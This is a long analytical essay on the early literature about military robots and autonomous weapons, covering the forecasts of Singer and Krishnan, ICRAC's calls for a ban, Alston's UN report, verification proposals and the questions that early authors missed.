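| Make manufacturers of civilian robots limit their autonomy and uses | Terrorists could convert them | Buyers may undo the limits |
| Forbid superintelligent computers to control weapons, and systems that retaliate automatically | One error could be catastrophic | He calls the danger "very hypothetical", so governments may not bother |

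The cap is his most original idea, and it comes from thinking about inspections, which most of the early authors ignored. The 1972 convention banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a massive scale. A treaty that allowed remotely operated weapons but banned autonomous ones would be even harder to check. A software update could make a Predator autonomous without changing its appearance, and no country would let foreign inspectors read its secret software. Counting every aircraft above a certain size avoids this problem.

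The cap would limit the damage armed drones could do but would not keep a human in charge of them. If a treaty allowed a country 200 armed drones, the country could make all 200 autonomous without breaking it. Krishnan thought there was no hurry, because the technology limited how many drones anyone could operate at once. But autonomy removes that limit, and once it does, the countries with the largest fleets would have the most to lose from a treaty.

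In 2013 he saw governments as a greater danger than the machines. A government that was losing a war might delete its robots' ethical safeguards, and a criminal one could use them for genocide, because a robot does not hesitate to kill. This is a strong objection to relying on a design like Arkin's, since the people the governor was meant to restrain would also have the power to remove it.

### What the reviewers said

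Gusterson wrote in American Scientist that Singer spends the first 180 pages hyping the technology, then becomes intelligent and sceptical in the second half. He accused Singer of believing too many Pentagon claims, such as the claim that a "pain ray" that heats the skin does no lasting harm. Krishnan was more careful about what appears to be the same device, mentioning serious concerns about its long-term effects. Gusterson also thought Singer had talked to too few critics outside the military and robotics. Singer did interview human rights workers, but his chapter on roboticists who refuse military money is the shortest in the book.

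To show how badly drones performed, Gusterson cited an estimate by David Kilcullen, an adviser to General Petraeus, that they had killed 14 Taliban and 700 civilians in Pakistan. But in a newspaper article that May, Kilcullen and Andrew Exum had compared 700 civilians with 14 terrorist leaders, leaving out ordinary fighters, and had attributed the 700 to Pakistani sources.

In *Book Review*, Bowyer, of Australia's defence science organisation, liked the first-hand accounts best. He disliked the upbeat preface but concluded that the book was sober. He also noticed that many of its witnesses were retired admirals and other senior officers who had become vice-presidents of robot companies. These witnesses had a financial interest in the future they described, though their accounts may be honest.

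Singer had defended his style in the February talk, before these reviews appeared. He said his field makes important issues dry and inaccessible, so he wrote as he would talk to friends, with jokes and references to films. His defense explains the tone but does not address the complaint about whom he believed.

Krishnan's book had a smaller, more academic readership. Marten Zwanenburg reviewed it in a human rights journal (*Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots*, 2010), and the library magazine *Choice* recommended it for courses in engineering ethics. According to an article in E-International Relations, Krishnan and Arkin had studied the subject in more depth than Human Rights Watch did in 2012. Krishnan told Dabringer that John Canning was not entirely happy with how the book described Canning's proposal, and promised to be more careful.

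The legal scholar Vik Kanwar reviewed both books, along with two others, in *Post-human humanitarian law* (2011). He argued that the law should focus more on the gradual removal of humans from the battlefield than on the arrival of robots. This is a useful correction to Singer's figures, which include bomb-disposal robots that remove nobody from a decision to kill but leave out software changes that let a Patriot battery fire sooner.

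### Whether any of it was inevitable

Singer and Krishnan both thought that robots would spread whatever anyone did. Singer told Dabringer that they were the future of war "like it or not", and that their use was growing along the same curve as gunpowder, machine guns and aircraft had. Krishnan expected people to get used to robots in everyday life as quickly as they had got used to mobile phones. He thought the public would accept robotic warfare after some time. But he said a taboo might develop against using robots in smaller wars, as one has against nuclear weapons.

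A growth curve of past military demand does not show that armies will want the next technology, and Singer's own material includes cases where they did not. According to Gusterson, the book describes how slowly the Air Force adopted drones, which lacked the glamour of jets and threatened expensive contracts. Bowyer quotes Singer's report that many people believed the Air Force had cancelled a combat drone, the X-45, to protect its next crewed fighter. The Army also kept the guns of SWORDS out of combat because its leaders did not trust them. Forecasts that treat adoption as automatic overlook the fact that institutions can refuse a weapon, for good or bad reasons.

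Comparing weapons with past successes has a related flaw. In his talk Singer claimed that science fiction predicts the future better than governments do, citing Wells, who foresaw atomic bombs and motorways. But people remember Wells's atomic bombs because they came true. A fair test would also count the things he imagined that did not, such as time machines and Martian invasions.

### How the forecasts look in 2026

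Singer quoted an Air Force general who thought that the next conflict might involve tens of thousands of robots. That number proved low. In October 2024 President Zelensky said that Ukraine could produce four million drones a year. The general meant far more capable robots than those of 2009, but most of Ukraine's drones have been small, cheap aircraft that a person steers by video. Many of their pilots work within range of enemy drones that target them, unlike the pilots Singer met in Nevada.

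Singer also reported a government warning that flying bombs would follow roadside bombs. Krishnan thought terrorists were too conservative to change methods that worked, and expected radio jammers to counter flying bombs if terrorists adopted them. By early 2017 Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Mosul. Jammers helped for a time, but by 2024 Russia and Ukraine were flying drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot block.

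Krishnan's worst mistake was about the kind of war to expect. He told Dabringer that weapons that attack only military objects would ideally be used against an armoured column crossing empty country, and that this situation was very unlikely in today's world. In February 2022 Russian armoured columns drove towards Kyiv, but they passed through towns full of civilians, so his doubts about letting machines choose the targets would still have applied.

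Singer's forecast about computing contains an arithmetic error. He said that computing power doubles every two years, so robots would be a billion times more powerful within 25 years. Doubling every two years for 25 years multiplies computing power by 2^12.5, or about 5,800. A billionfold increase in that time would take about 30 doublings, or one every ten months.

Singer was right that weapons which choose their own targets were on the way. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, writes in the present tense of systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention, and reports a dramatic rise in software that can do the same to computer networks. But Singer said only "It is coming" and gave no date, so his prediction could have come true in almost any later year. The Joint Forces Command study in his book made a riskier prediction,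 that autonomous robots would be normal on the battlefield within 20 years. That period has now passed, and the typical armed drone still has a human pilot, though software increasingly steers the last stretch of the flight.

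## The International Committee for Robot Arms Control and the first calls for regulation

Krishnan proposed narrow limits on military robots because he doubted that anyone could outlaw autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow wanted governments to consider a ban as well. The four had read one another's papers and found they shared many worries. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them online, and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that American military plans had included robots able to choose their own targets since the early 2000s, but governments had not discussed them internationally.

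Sparrow had argued for limits on military robots that spring in *Predators or plowshares* (2009), an article in an engineers' magazine. He acknowledged that armed forces had many reasons to want robots, and thought this made limits more urgent, because a treaty is only needed when armed forces want the weapon.

### The five points of the founding statement

In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders called for urgent international talks on arms control for military robots. They listed five things that the talks should consider:

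- the potential of robots to lower the threshold of armed conflict
- a ban on armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people"
- limits on the range and weapons of remotely operated systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons
- a ban on robot weapons in space

The founders raised Asaro's worry that robots lower the threshold for starting wars, but they asked only for a discussion of it. Their proposed ban on autonomous weapons had no exceptions, so it could have covered the Phalanx, a ship gun that shoots at missiles. But their reason for the ban, that machines should not decide to kill people, hardly applies to such a gun.

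The limits on remotely operated weapons are based on arms control concerns. An armed drone that can circle near a border for a day gives the country on the other side very little warning of an attack, even if a conscientious officer is flying it. The limits do not follow from Sparrow's argument about responsibility, because he held that the person who fires such a weapon is responsible for it.

Taken literally, the nuclear ban would have covered every ballistic missile, because missiles have no crew. The ban on robot space weapons would also have forbidden nearly all weapons in orbit, because almost any such weapon would be uncrewed. It would have gone further than a 1967 treaty that forbids states to put nuclear weapons into orbit but allows conventional ones.

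### Berlin, September 2010

The committee held its first workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010, the dates given in Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung's *Arms Control for Robots* (2010). The Bundesstiftung, a German foundation for peace research, paid for it together with a British charity, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Artificial intelligence researchers, arms control specialists, human rights advocates and government officials took part, according to a *New York Times* article quoted by ICRAC (2010). Most of the participants voted for a longer and firmer statement:

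| Subject | Founders, 2009 | Berlin majority, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Consider a ban | Ban them, with some possible exceptions |
| Remotely operated weapons | Consider limits on range, weapons and threatening deployment | Restrict range, payload, endurance and the number each state may have |
| Very small armed vehicles | Not mentioned | Restrict those below a minimum size |
| Nuclear weapons | Consider a ban on arming any unmanned system with them | Ban arming new kinds of system with them |
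| Space weapons | Consider a ban on robotic ones | Ban robotic ones |
| Borders | Not mentioned | A vehicle without a crew has no special right to cross them |

The Berlin majority held that machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and that at least one person must be legally accountable for each such decision and its foreseeable consequences. They applied this to decisions to kill, injure or incapacitate people, to start a fight between military units, and to start a war. Their position therefore rules out a robot that fires tear gas on its own, although Lin and colleagues had suggested non-lethal weapons as a cautious first step.

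They allowed exceptions where automation had long been customary, or where there was a compelling case that it was needed to protect people from immediate threats. This could be a large loophole, because a robot escorting a convoy also protects people from immediate threats. The majority narrowed it by rejecting the claim that robots must be free to fire to defend themselves. A Phalanx gun would probably qualify on a crewed ship but not on an uncrewed one.

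ICRAC notes that the participants disagreed about details of the statement and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy, and that some could not vote or sign because of their employers. It does not give the number of votes or the dissenters' arguments, so a reader cannot tell whether the dissenters thought the statement too strict or too weak.

Twenty-one people signed, ten with addresses in Germany, five in the United States, four in Britain, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia. None came from Israel, South Korea, Russia, China or Pakistan. Krishnan signed despite his doubts, which is consistent if he thought a ban was worth demanding anyway. Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who wrote *Moral Machines*, signed too. The signatures are good evidence that people who studied how to make machines behave morally could still oppose letting machines decide to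 kill. The signatories also claimed that the long-term risks of these weapons outweigh any short-term benefits, but they gave no estimates, and their signatures are not evidence for the claim.

The press reaction was mixed. The Register (2010) claimed that "nobody serious" had paid any attention to Sharkey's concerns.

### Altmann's criteria

The limits on numbers and size resemble Altmann's proposals. He had worked on military nanotechnology before turning to robots, and in both fields he used preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies deploy it. Governments did this in 1995, when they banned the use of lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and all trade in them, before they were in general use.

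Altmann first studies what a technology is likely to make possible, then how armed forces would use it. He judges the result against a set of criteria and looks for limits that inspectors could check without blocking useful civilian work. The criteria fall into three groups:

- Arms control and law: whether the weapon would undermine existing treaties, break the laws of war or help to deliver weapons of mass destruction.
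- Stability: whether it would make a military confrontation more dangerous, start an arms race or spread to other countries and groups.
- People and society: whether it would endanger human beings, the environment or political life.

Armed uninhabited vehicles do badly in every group. A drone that takes off from land and crashes into its target is hard to distinguish from the ground-launched cruise missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy in 1987. Altmann told a London audience that other states would probably follow if the American programmes succeeded (British Pugwash, *Armed robots and military nanotechnology*, 2010). Steve Wright, who signed the Berlin statement, told the *Guardian* that every arms fair was now selling drones and that it was naive to expect them to stay in government hands (ICRAC, 2010). In his interview for Dabringer's volume, Altmann said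 that terrorists were also likely to use them.

The criteria are not weighted, so if a weapon spared civilians but made a confrontation between two armies more dangerous, the analyst would have to decide which effect mattered more. Altmann usually gave priority to stability between states. In *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2017), he described his later lecture course as taking a global, long-term view that was "not limited to present asymmetric scenarios". Most of the other early authors were thinking about Iraq and Afghanistan, where only one side had armed robots.

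### Two robot forces facing each other

Altmann feared what would happen when both sides had armed drones. If two hostile states were patrolling the same stretch of sea and two of their drones were 10 kilometres apart, a missile flying one kilometre per second would cover that distance in ten seconds. A remote pilot would lose a second or two to the satellite link and need several more to work out what had happened. A side that waited for its pilots might lose its aircraft, so each side would have a reason to let the software fire first and to worry that the other had already done so.

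Mistakes would then matter much more. Suppose, using invented figures, that the drones meet 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, and that the software mistakes a flash of sunlight for a missile launch in one encounter in 100,000. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is 1 − 0.99999⁷³⁰⁰⁰, or about 52 per cent. The mistaken drone would fire, and the other side's drones would correctly shoot back. Neither state could rule this out by testing, because it would have to test its software against the other's, which is secret.

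Something similar happened on the American stock market in May 2010, when prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour while computers traded with one another. The exchanges later cancelled many of the strangest trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames escalated less over lost drones than over lost crewed aircraft, so governments might stop such an escalation if they had time to intervene. Altmann developed this concern with Frank Sauer, another Berlin signatory, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

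### How inspectors could check

Krishnan had noticed that inspectors can count machines, although critics objected that nobody could verify limits on robots. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters of NATO and the Soviet bloc. The parties exchanged lists of their equipment and let inspectors visit their bases to check. ICRAC summarises Altmann's view that the treaty's definitions already covered most uncrewed land and air vehicles. If governments would not ban armed uncrewed vehicles outright, he wanted similar limits in other regions. He also wanted a ban on attacks without a human decision in each case, and further bans that would cover very small armed vehicles, which are easy to hide.

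Autonomy is harder to check. The Aegis fire-control computer on American warships has four settings. At one extreme, people control the decision to fire, and at the other, the computer does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship. An inspector could confirm that the computer was set to leave the decision to people, but the crew could change the setting after the inspector left.

The Berlin majority nevertheless called their principle "verifiable" without explaining how it could be verified. The most promising method relies on records. If every armed vehicle stored what its sensors showed and who approved each attack, investigators could check a suspicious strike afterwards. Altmann and Mark Gubrud, also a signatory, proposed something like this in 2013, with cryptographic codes to reveal whether anyone had altered the records. This would catch a state that cheated in small wars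 and had to answer for particular strikes, but it would do little to stop a state from keeping autonomous software in reserve for a large war, the case that worried Altmann most.

### Alston's report to the United Nations

Philip Alston, an Australian law professor, was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings. His last report to the General Assembly is dated August 2010, a month before the Berlin workshop. The Express Tribune reported that his successor, Christof Heyns, presented the report's warnings to the Assembly's human rights committee.

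In *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Alston (2010) complained that human rights organisations reacted to new technology only after it was in use. He thought they had neglected robots because the information stayed in military laboratories, few had the expertise, and the robots' advantages seemed so attractive. He pointed out that rich countries were developing the machines while poorer countries would bear most of the harm.

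Alston reported that since about 2007 Israel had mounted remotely controlled machine guns on watchtowers along the border with Gaza. In March 2010 an attack with these guns killed one person and wounded four others, and press accounts did not make clear whether they were gunmen or farmers. There were plans to remove the human from the system altogether. Alston also cited research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled two unmanned aircraft instead of one. This casts doubt on the idea that a person "on the loop" could supervise a swarm.

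Some of his facts about autonomy were wrong. He wrote that no armed robot had yet attacked a target with more than partial automation, which overlooks the Patriot batteries' mistakes in 2003. He also listed Israel's Harpy drone among the weapons whose targets a person chooses, although it finds its own targets.

Alston did not ask for a ban. He asked the Secretary-General to convene officers, officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to work out how robots could comply with the law. They were to consider three requirements:

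- An unmanned weapon should be at least as safe as a comparable crewed one.
- The developers should test its reliability and performance before deployment.
- It should carry recorders that allow investigators to establish what happened.

The requirement for recorders was the most useful, because Alston had heard that existing systems kept no such records, so soldiers could blame the machine and nobody could check. The safety requirement is weaker than it looks, because a robot could meet the safety rules for a fighter aircraft and still be unable to recognise a surrendering soldier. Those rules mostly concern crashes and faulty weapons, and leave that judgement to the pilot.

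He left it to the experts to decide whether lethal force should ever be fully automated. His footnotes cite Sparrow, Sharkey, Asaro, Arkin, Borenstein, and Lin and colleagues, so diplomats could find most of the early literature through the report.

### Treaties and softer rules

Marchant, Allenby and colleagues (2011), in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, compared ways governments could control such weapons. The eleven authors included Arkin, Lin, a retired general and a US Navy lawyer. They thought the wisdom of the committee's proposed treaty was "far from clear" and noted that the committee was small, but also that private campaigners had brought about the ban on landmines.

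They showed that a treaty can restrict the acquisition, development, testing, deployment, transfer or use of a weapon without forbidding all of these. The nuclear test ban of 1963, for example, let governments keep their bombs, and an inter-American convention on conventional arms only requires its members to report what they import and export. They also warned that treaties generally bind only the states that join them, that those states can leave, and that terrorists do not sign treaties.

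The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could be extended to cover robots, as it has separate protocols on landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Marchant and colleagues thought the best argument for including autonomous weapons would be that they cause unnecessary suffering. This seems mistaken, since a bullet fired by a robot does the same damage as one fired by a soldier. The convention also covers weapons with indiscriminate effects, and Sharkey's doubts about whether robots could recognise civilians fit that category much better.

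They expected governments to begin with "soft law", rules that nobody can enforce:

| Approach | Their example | Its weakness for armed robots |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Safety guidelines that geneticists drew up after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California | Rival codes can appear, and none takes precedence |
| Regular talks between officials | The Australia Group, in which 41 countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons | It depends on each government's good faith |
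| Confidence-building measures | A limited moratorium, or sharing technical information | Armed forces guard their software closely |
| Framework convention | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | It has little content at the start |

The Asilomar example is less encouraging than it looks. Once the National Institutes of Health had adopted the guidelines, American geneticists who ignored them risked losing public research money. An army that ignored a code on robots would not face that risk, because it would be paying for the research itself.

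The framework convention is the most interesting option because it addresses the objection that regulation was premature, which Lin and colleagues had raised against a halt to research. The British scholar David Collingridge had described the dilemma in 1980, writing that early on nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and later too many people depend on it. Under a framework convention, governments first agree only to meet regularly, and they add binding rules as they learn more. The Vienna Convention was weak, but two years later it led to the Montreal Protocol, which governments then strengthened step by step. Marchant and colleagues thought there was already enough information to start such a process for robots.

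The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK in German) urged Western countries to limit themselves while they still led the technology and could set the terms. It doubted that they would, because Germany, long one of the strongest supporters of arms control, was turning to drones too.

### The civilians a ban might cost

Arkin thought robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, and Marchant and colleagues listed his reasons. If he was right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Altmann would reply that Arkin compares robots with soldiers within a war and leaves out their effect on how many wars there are. Suppose that robots cut the civilian deaths in each war by 30 per cent. If they also made wars 43 per cent more frequent, total civilian deaths would stay about the same, since 0.7 × 1.43 is about 1. Nobody knew either figure, so the argument depended on which risk a government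 preferred to take.

A ban could preserve some of the benefit of Arkin's governor, which could check attacks that a person had already chosen and block the unlawful ones. The Berlin majority objected to machines that decide to use force, and a governor used this way could only block it. But it would not help where jammed radio links prevented anyone from choosing the target.

By the end of 2011 the Secretary-General had not convened Alston's experts, and no government had proposed negotiations on a treaty.

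## What the texts assumed and what they missed

When governments took up military robots, they inherited questions that a few authors had chosen between 2006 and 2012. The table below sorts ten questions by how fully the main texts dealt with them. "Argued" means the author gave reasons for a position, and "mentioned" means the author raised the question but did little with it. Because a passing remark in a long book is easy to miss, the last column covers only two short texts, the page on military robots in Veruggio's Roadmap and the 2009 mission statement of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

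| Question | Argued | Mentioned | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for a wrongful killing? | Sparrow; Asaro; Lin and colleagues; Krishnan | Roadmap page | Committee statement |
| Can a robot tell soldiers from civilians? | Sharkey; Canning; Lin and colleagues | Sparrow; Arkin | Roadmap page; committee statement |
| Do robots make wars easier to start? | Asaro; Singer; Lin and colleagues (against) | Sharkey; committee statement | Roadmap page |
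| Who else will get them? | Altmann; Krishnan | Sharkey; Lin and colleagues | Roadmap page; committee statement |
| Can an enemy hack or capture them? | None at length | Lin and colleagues; Veruggio, in 2010 | Roadmap page; committee statement |
| Do they make crises between states more dangerous? | Altmann; Asaro | Lin and colleagues; Krishnan; committee statement | Roadmap page |
| Do they violate the dignity of the people they kill? | Sparrow (as respect for enemies); Asaro, in 2012 | Lin and colleagues | Roadmap page; committee statement |
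| Must a human control each attack? | Asaro and Sharkey (for); Lin and colleagues and Krishnan (against) | Committee statement | Roadmap page |
| What if software recommends targets to a human? | None at length | Sparrow; Singer | Roadmap page; committee statement |
| How do the people under attack see it? | None at length | Singer; Sharkey; Lin and colleagues | Roadmap page; committee statement |

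The texts focus most on the moment when a machine fires at someone. They say much less about the software that might pick out that person beforehand, and about what the person would think of it. Several assumptions shared by nearly all the texts help explain this.

### One robot in place of one soldier

Lin and colleagues open their study by asking readers to imagine robots that "replace the human soldier". Arkin's robot and the Roadmap's humanoids also do a fighter's job, and Sparrow's bomber does a pilot's. Robots in these roles are easy to compare with people. Lin and colleagues describe a "military Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it can pass for human in conversation. A robot would pass the military test if it used no more violence than a human soldier would need for the same task.

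Comparing one robot with one soldier overlooks the fact that armies use many robots, and copies of a program share its mistakes. Suppose an army has 100 checkpoints, each guarded by a soldier with a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a local greeting for a threat. On average, one soldier makes the mistake. Now suppose robots running identical software replace the soldiers, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this software misreads the greeting. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no robot makes it and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. The army can correct every robot with one update, which it cannot do with soldiers, but many people may be dead by then.

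Lin and colleagues considered teams of robots, and wrote that nobody knew how to organise them, whether in a hierarchy, in small units or with no central control. They expected robots to negotiate over tasks, and asked who would decide if an aircraft and a ground vehicle disagreed. These were good questions, but their standard for deploying a robot was still a comparison with the typical soldier.

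A soldier in combat is also the wrong benchmark for some robots. Lin and colleagues expected machines to behave better than soldiers because soldiers act under stress and adrenaline. But a Predator operator in Nevada is not under fire and has less reason to panic than an infantryman in Iraq, so an autonomous Predator would have to do better than the operator.

The texts compared the machine with a remote operator once, when they argued that armies could eventually drop the "eyes on target" rule. There is a delay between the operator's command and the weapon firing, and the link can fail, so a machine close to the target might judge the scene better. This is a good reason to let the machine cancel a shot when a child runs into the street, but not to let it choose the target, because the operator can do that before the delay begins.

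### Autonomy as a line that armies had yet to cross

George Bekey told Dabringer that a Predator is a robot when it takes off, navigates and lands, but not when a person releases its missile. If the machine were ever given that decision, he said, it would be a robot in that respect too. Bekey was describing autonomy one function at a time, which is more accurate than calling a whole aircraft autonomous. But he and most of the other authors treated autonomous weapon release as the threshold that mattered, and they expected it to be crossed in the future. Lin and colleagues described the technology for fully autonomous robots as "near but not quite in hand".

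Writers in the field already had evidence that armed forces possessed weapons that could fire without human approval for each shot. In Dabringer's volume, Canning lists the Aegis system on American warships in its "auto-special" mode, the Patriot in a similar mode, and the CAPTOR mine. He considered them acceptable because they attack objects and not people, though the Patriot's mistakes in 2003 killed the crews of two aircraft.

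Krishnan, in the same volume, asked how anyone could establish after an attack that a human had been in the loop. If one person supervises many machines and steps in only when something goes wrong, an army can still claim that a human was in control. An officer with two seconds to approve a computer's choice also counts as being in the loop, but may contribute nothing to the decision. Krishnan's question is more useful than asking whether a weapon is autonomous, because investigators could answer it by looking at how long the person had, what the screen showed and how often anyone had refused.

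### An American robot

Lin and colleagues took the American military's code of ethics as the standard for robots, a reasonable starting point for a US Navy study. They also feared that enemies would capture or hack robots and unleash them "against us", and they considered the political damage that atrocities would do to the United States.

The American standard affects what the rules require when it is unclear whether someone is a civilian. The 1977 protocol requires an attacker to treat such a person as a civilian. It binds Britain and Germany, but the United States has never ratified it. Programmers would have to decide what a robot does in these cases, so software that met the American code might be unlawful for an ally that bought it.

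The same standpoint made Lin and colleagues complacent about crises between states. They suggested that the United States might avoid war by building a force so powerful that nobody would risk fighting it. They conceded that this could start an arms race, but added that the approach seemed to be working with nuclear weapons. An opposing government might see such a force as a reason to arm or strike early, as Altmann feared.

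They also thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would inadvertently start a war in the near or medium term. But earlier in the study they had asked when a robot aircraft might chase an enemy across a border, and had warned that its maps and satellite navigation could be wrong. An armed aircraft that entered another country by mistake could fairly obviously start a war.

Other authors were less tied to the American point of view. Krishnan worried about dictators using robots on their own people, and Sharkey wanted anyone planning an attack to ignore the victims' nationality. But the Navy-funded study was the most comprehensive of the early texts, and a reader who started there would have learned to see robots from the point of view of the side using them.

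### Law in place of morality

Lin and colleagues used the laws of war as a "proxy" for morality, partly to avoid the question of how law and morality are related, which they called "a minefield for ethics". Arkin's governor relies on the same substitution. His critics often judged robots by the law too, and Sharkey's main objection was that robots would break it.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how little independence this gives a robot. They imagined rules of engagement that allow attacks into a country with which the United States is not at war, and wrote that such rules arguably violate the laws of war because the attacks may not be in self-defence. To refuse an order to attack under these rules, the robot would have to judge whether a state was entitled to use force across a border, a question lawyers were still disputing over the American strikes in Pakistan. In practice, the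 government that owned the robot would supply its own lawyers' answer, and the robot would carry out the attack.

Colin Allen, a consultant on the study, saw a related weakness in Arkin's design. He told Dabringer that Arkin treated the rules as known, fixed and not open to interpretation. Allen thought this was possible only because Arkin assumed a well-defined battlefield and identifiable enemies. If so, the proxy works best in a kind of war that the United States was not fighting in 2010.

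### What the authors saw early

Some of the texts' warnings have lasted well. Lin and colleagues attacked the common belief that robots do only what people program them to do. They noted that teams write programs with millions of lines, that no member knows the whole program, and that its parts can interact in ways nobody tested. They argued that learning makes robots even harder to predict, because designers who knew what a robot would learn would program it directly instead.

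That argument needs a small qualification. An engineer may be confident that a trained program will recognise most tanks without being able to write down how it does so. But the engineer cannot predict which tanks it will miss or which tractors it will mistake for tanks. Killing a family on a tractor is one of these unpredicted errors, so the argument's conclusion still holds in the cases that matter.

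Lin and colleagues noted that neural networks give no explanation of their choices, and Allen made the same point to Dabringer about complex learning systems in general. In Lin and colleagues' hybrid design, explicit virtues would supply the missing reasons. But those reasons might not be what actually caused the action, in which case an investigator could read a clear explanation and still not know why the robot fired.

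Events soon confirmed the worry about hacking and capture. In December 2009 the press reported that insurgents in Iraq had used software costing about $26 to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. Two years later Iran displayed a nearly intact American stealth drone, the RQ-170. Iran claimed to have brought it down by electronic attack, which American officials denied. Either way, the capture supported Lin and colleagues' warning.

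### The circle of authors

The authors read one another's work closely. Bekey told Dabringer that Arkin's work and some of Sharkey's papers preceded the Navy-funded study, and both men appear in its acknowledgments. The spring 2009 issue of one engineers' magazine included Canning's proposal to attack weapons instead of people, Asaro's article on drone operators and Sparrow's call for arms control. Dabringer then interviewed most of the same people for his volume.

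The exchanges within this group were useful. Arkin designed his responsibility advisor with Sparrow's objection in mind, and his bet with Sharkey put a date on his optimistic prediction about target recognition. Its members also disagreed about the weapons themselves, since some wanted to build autonomous weapons and others wanted to ban them.

The field was small, so repeated references to the same evidence could look like independent confirmation. Arkin, Lin and colleagues, and Sharkey, for example, all referred to the Army's survey of troops in Iraq. They also had a similar view of what the subject was. They disagreed about whether a robot should shoot, and so rarely asked who had compiled the list of targets. None of the main authors wrote from Pakistan, Afghanistan or Gaza.

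Singer made a similar complaint about researchers generally, telling Dabringer that "we are often speaking only to ourselves". But in those years the alternative was often no discussion of robots at all. He recalled a Washington conference on what was revolutionary in war, attended by leading experts and military officers, where nobody said the word "robot".

### Gaps that the authors could have noticed

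It is fair to fault a text from 2008 for missing a question if the drones, air defences and data systems of its time should have led its writers to ask it, but not for failing to foresee the machines of the 2020s.

Objections based on human dignity required no new technology. In Veruggio's Roadmap, the section on scope uses the word "dignity" only about robots, calling it premature to discuss whether they might have a "sense of dignity" or deserve the dignity owed to human workers. Its stated subject is the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, which leaves out the people a robot attacks. Lin and colleagues explained Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and the respect for human dignity that goes with it. They then discussed whether a robot could follow Kant's principle, but not whether being killed by one would violate the respect he thought every person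 deserved.

Sparrow's argument about respect for enemies shows that philosophers could have asked in 2007 whether killing people with robots disrespects them. They would have had to answer the obvious objection that killing someone with a shell fired from 20 miles away is no more respectful. That objection is strong, but it is a reason to debate the question.

These writers also had ways to learn how people under attack saw these weapons. Lin and colleagues considered whether robots patrolling an occupied city might make peace harder by offending its residents. They expected the residents' worries to "soon ease", since robots would not rape, steal food or taunt anyone, and they suggested making the machines look friendly. They had a point about crimes by troops, but they cited no resident of any occupied city, and a family may resent the occupation itself even if the machines behave well.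 A friendly appearance could also endanger children if it led them to approach an armed robot.

Sharkey took the residents more seriously. He told Dabringer that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, understood that killing civilians creates insurgents because relatives of the dead take up arms, though that is still a commander's reason for caring about them. Singer had interviewed insurgents and journalists, so travel and language did not rule out interviewing residents. In September 2012, law clinics at Stanford and New York University published interviews with people from the part of Pakistan that American drones patrolled. They described constant fear, and some said they avoided funerals and other gatherings. Remote operators flew the drones, so much of what residents feared probably had nothing to do with autonomy.

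The largest gap was software that recommends targets, though the authors came close to discussing it several times. Bekey's definition excluded it, because he told Dabringer that a robot is a physical system and "not only software residing on a computer". Lin and colleagues wrote in one sentence that their discussion might apply equally well to autonomous computer networks, then concentrated on armed machines. Sparrow raised the problem directly with his example of a pilot who shoots at an icon that a computer has labelled as an enemy.

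Allen also had the right examples. He told Dabringer that machines were already making choices with moral consequences when they approved credit card payments or allocated hospital resources, and he asked what a battlefield robot "or your bank's computer" would need to know to decide well. Dabringer brought up a US Department of Homeland Security project to detect hostile intent in travellers. Such a system identifies suspects for an official and kills nobody, but an army could use the same idea to identify targets for a pilot.

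Asaro's 2009 article, *Modeling the Moral User*, was probably the best starting point. As Dabringer and Canning summarise it, Asaro wanted designers of remote-control systems to study how operators make moral decisions, what operators need to see and feel, how people compare values and estimate risks, and which ethical standards society wants the system to promote. Asaro thought that some stress might be necessary, because an operator who feels nothing may decide badly. He also asked whether ethical software would make the person using it more ethical. Researchers could have asked the same question about a targeting program by testing whether officers reject its bad suggestions or simply approve them.

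The need for such tests was visible by 2012. The Vincennes and Patriot shootings had already raised doubts about whether crews would challenge a computer's label. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. Training software on these records would teach it that a man killed by a drone was an enemy fighter. The problem lies in the records, so a critic of data systems could have pointed it out at once without examining any particular program.

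Secrecy excuses some of the omission. In 2015 *The Intercept* published slides from 2012 about SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that searched phone records in Pakistan for people who moved like al-Qaeda couriers. It gave a high score to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who met militants for his work. No published evidence shows that the program chose anyone for a drone strike. The philosophers and roboticists could not have known about SKYNET, but they knew that software labelled aircraft and that people trusted the labels, so they could have asked what would happen when software began to label people.

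## How the early questions entered law, policy and UN talks

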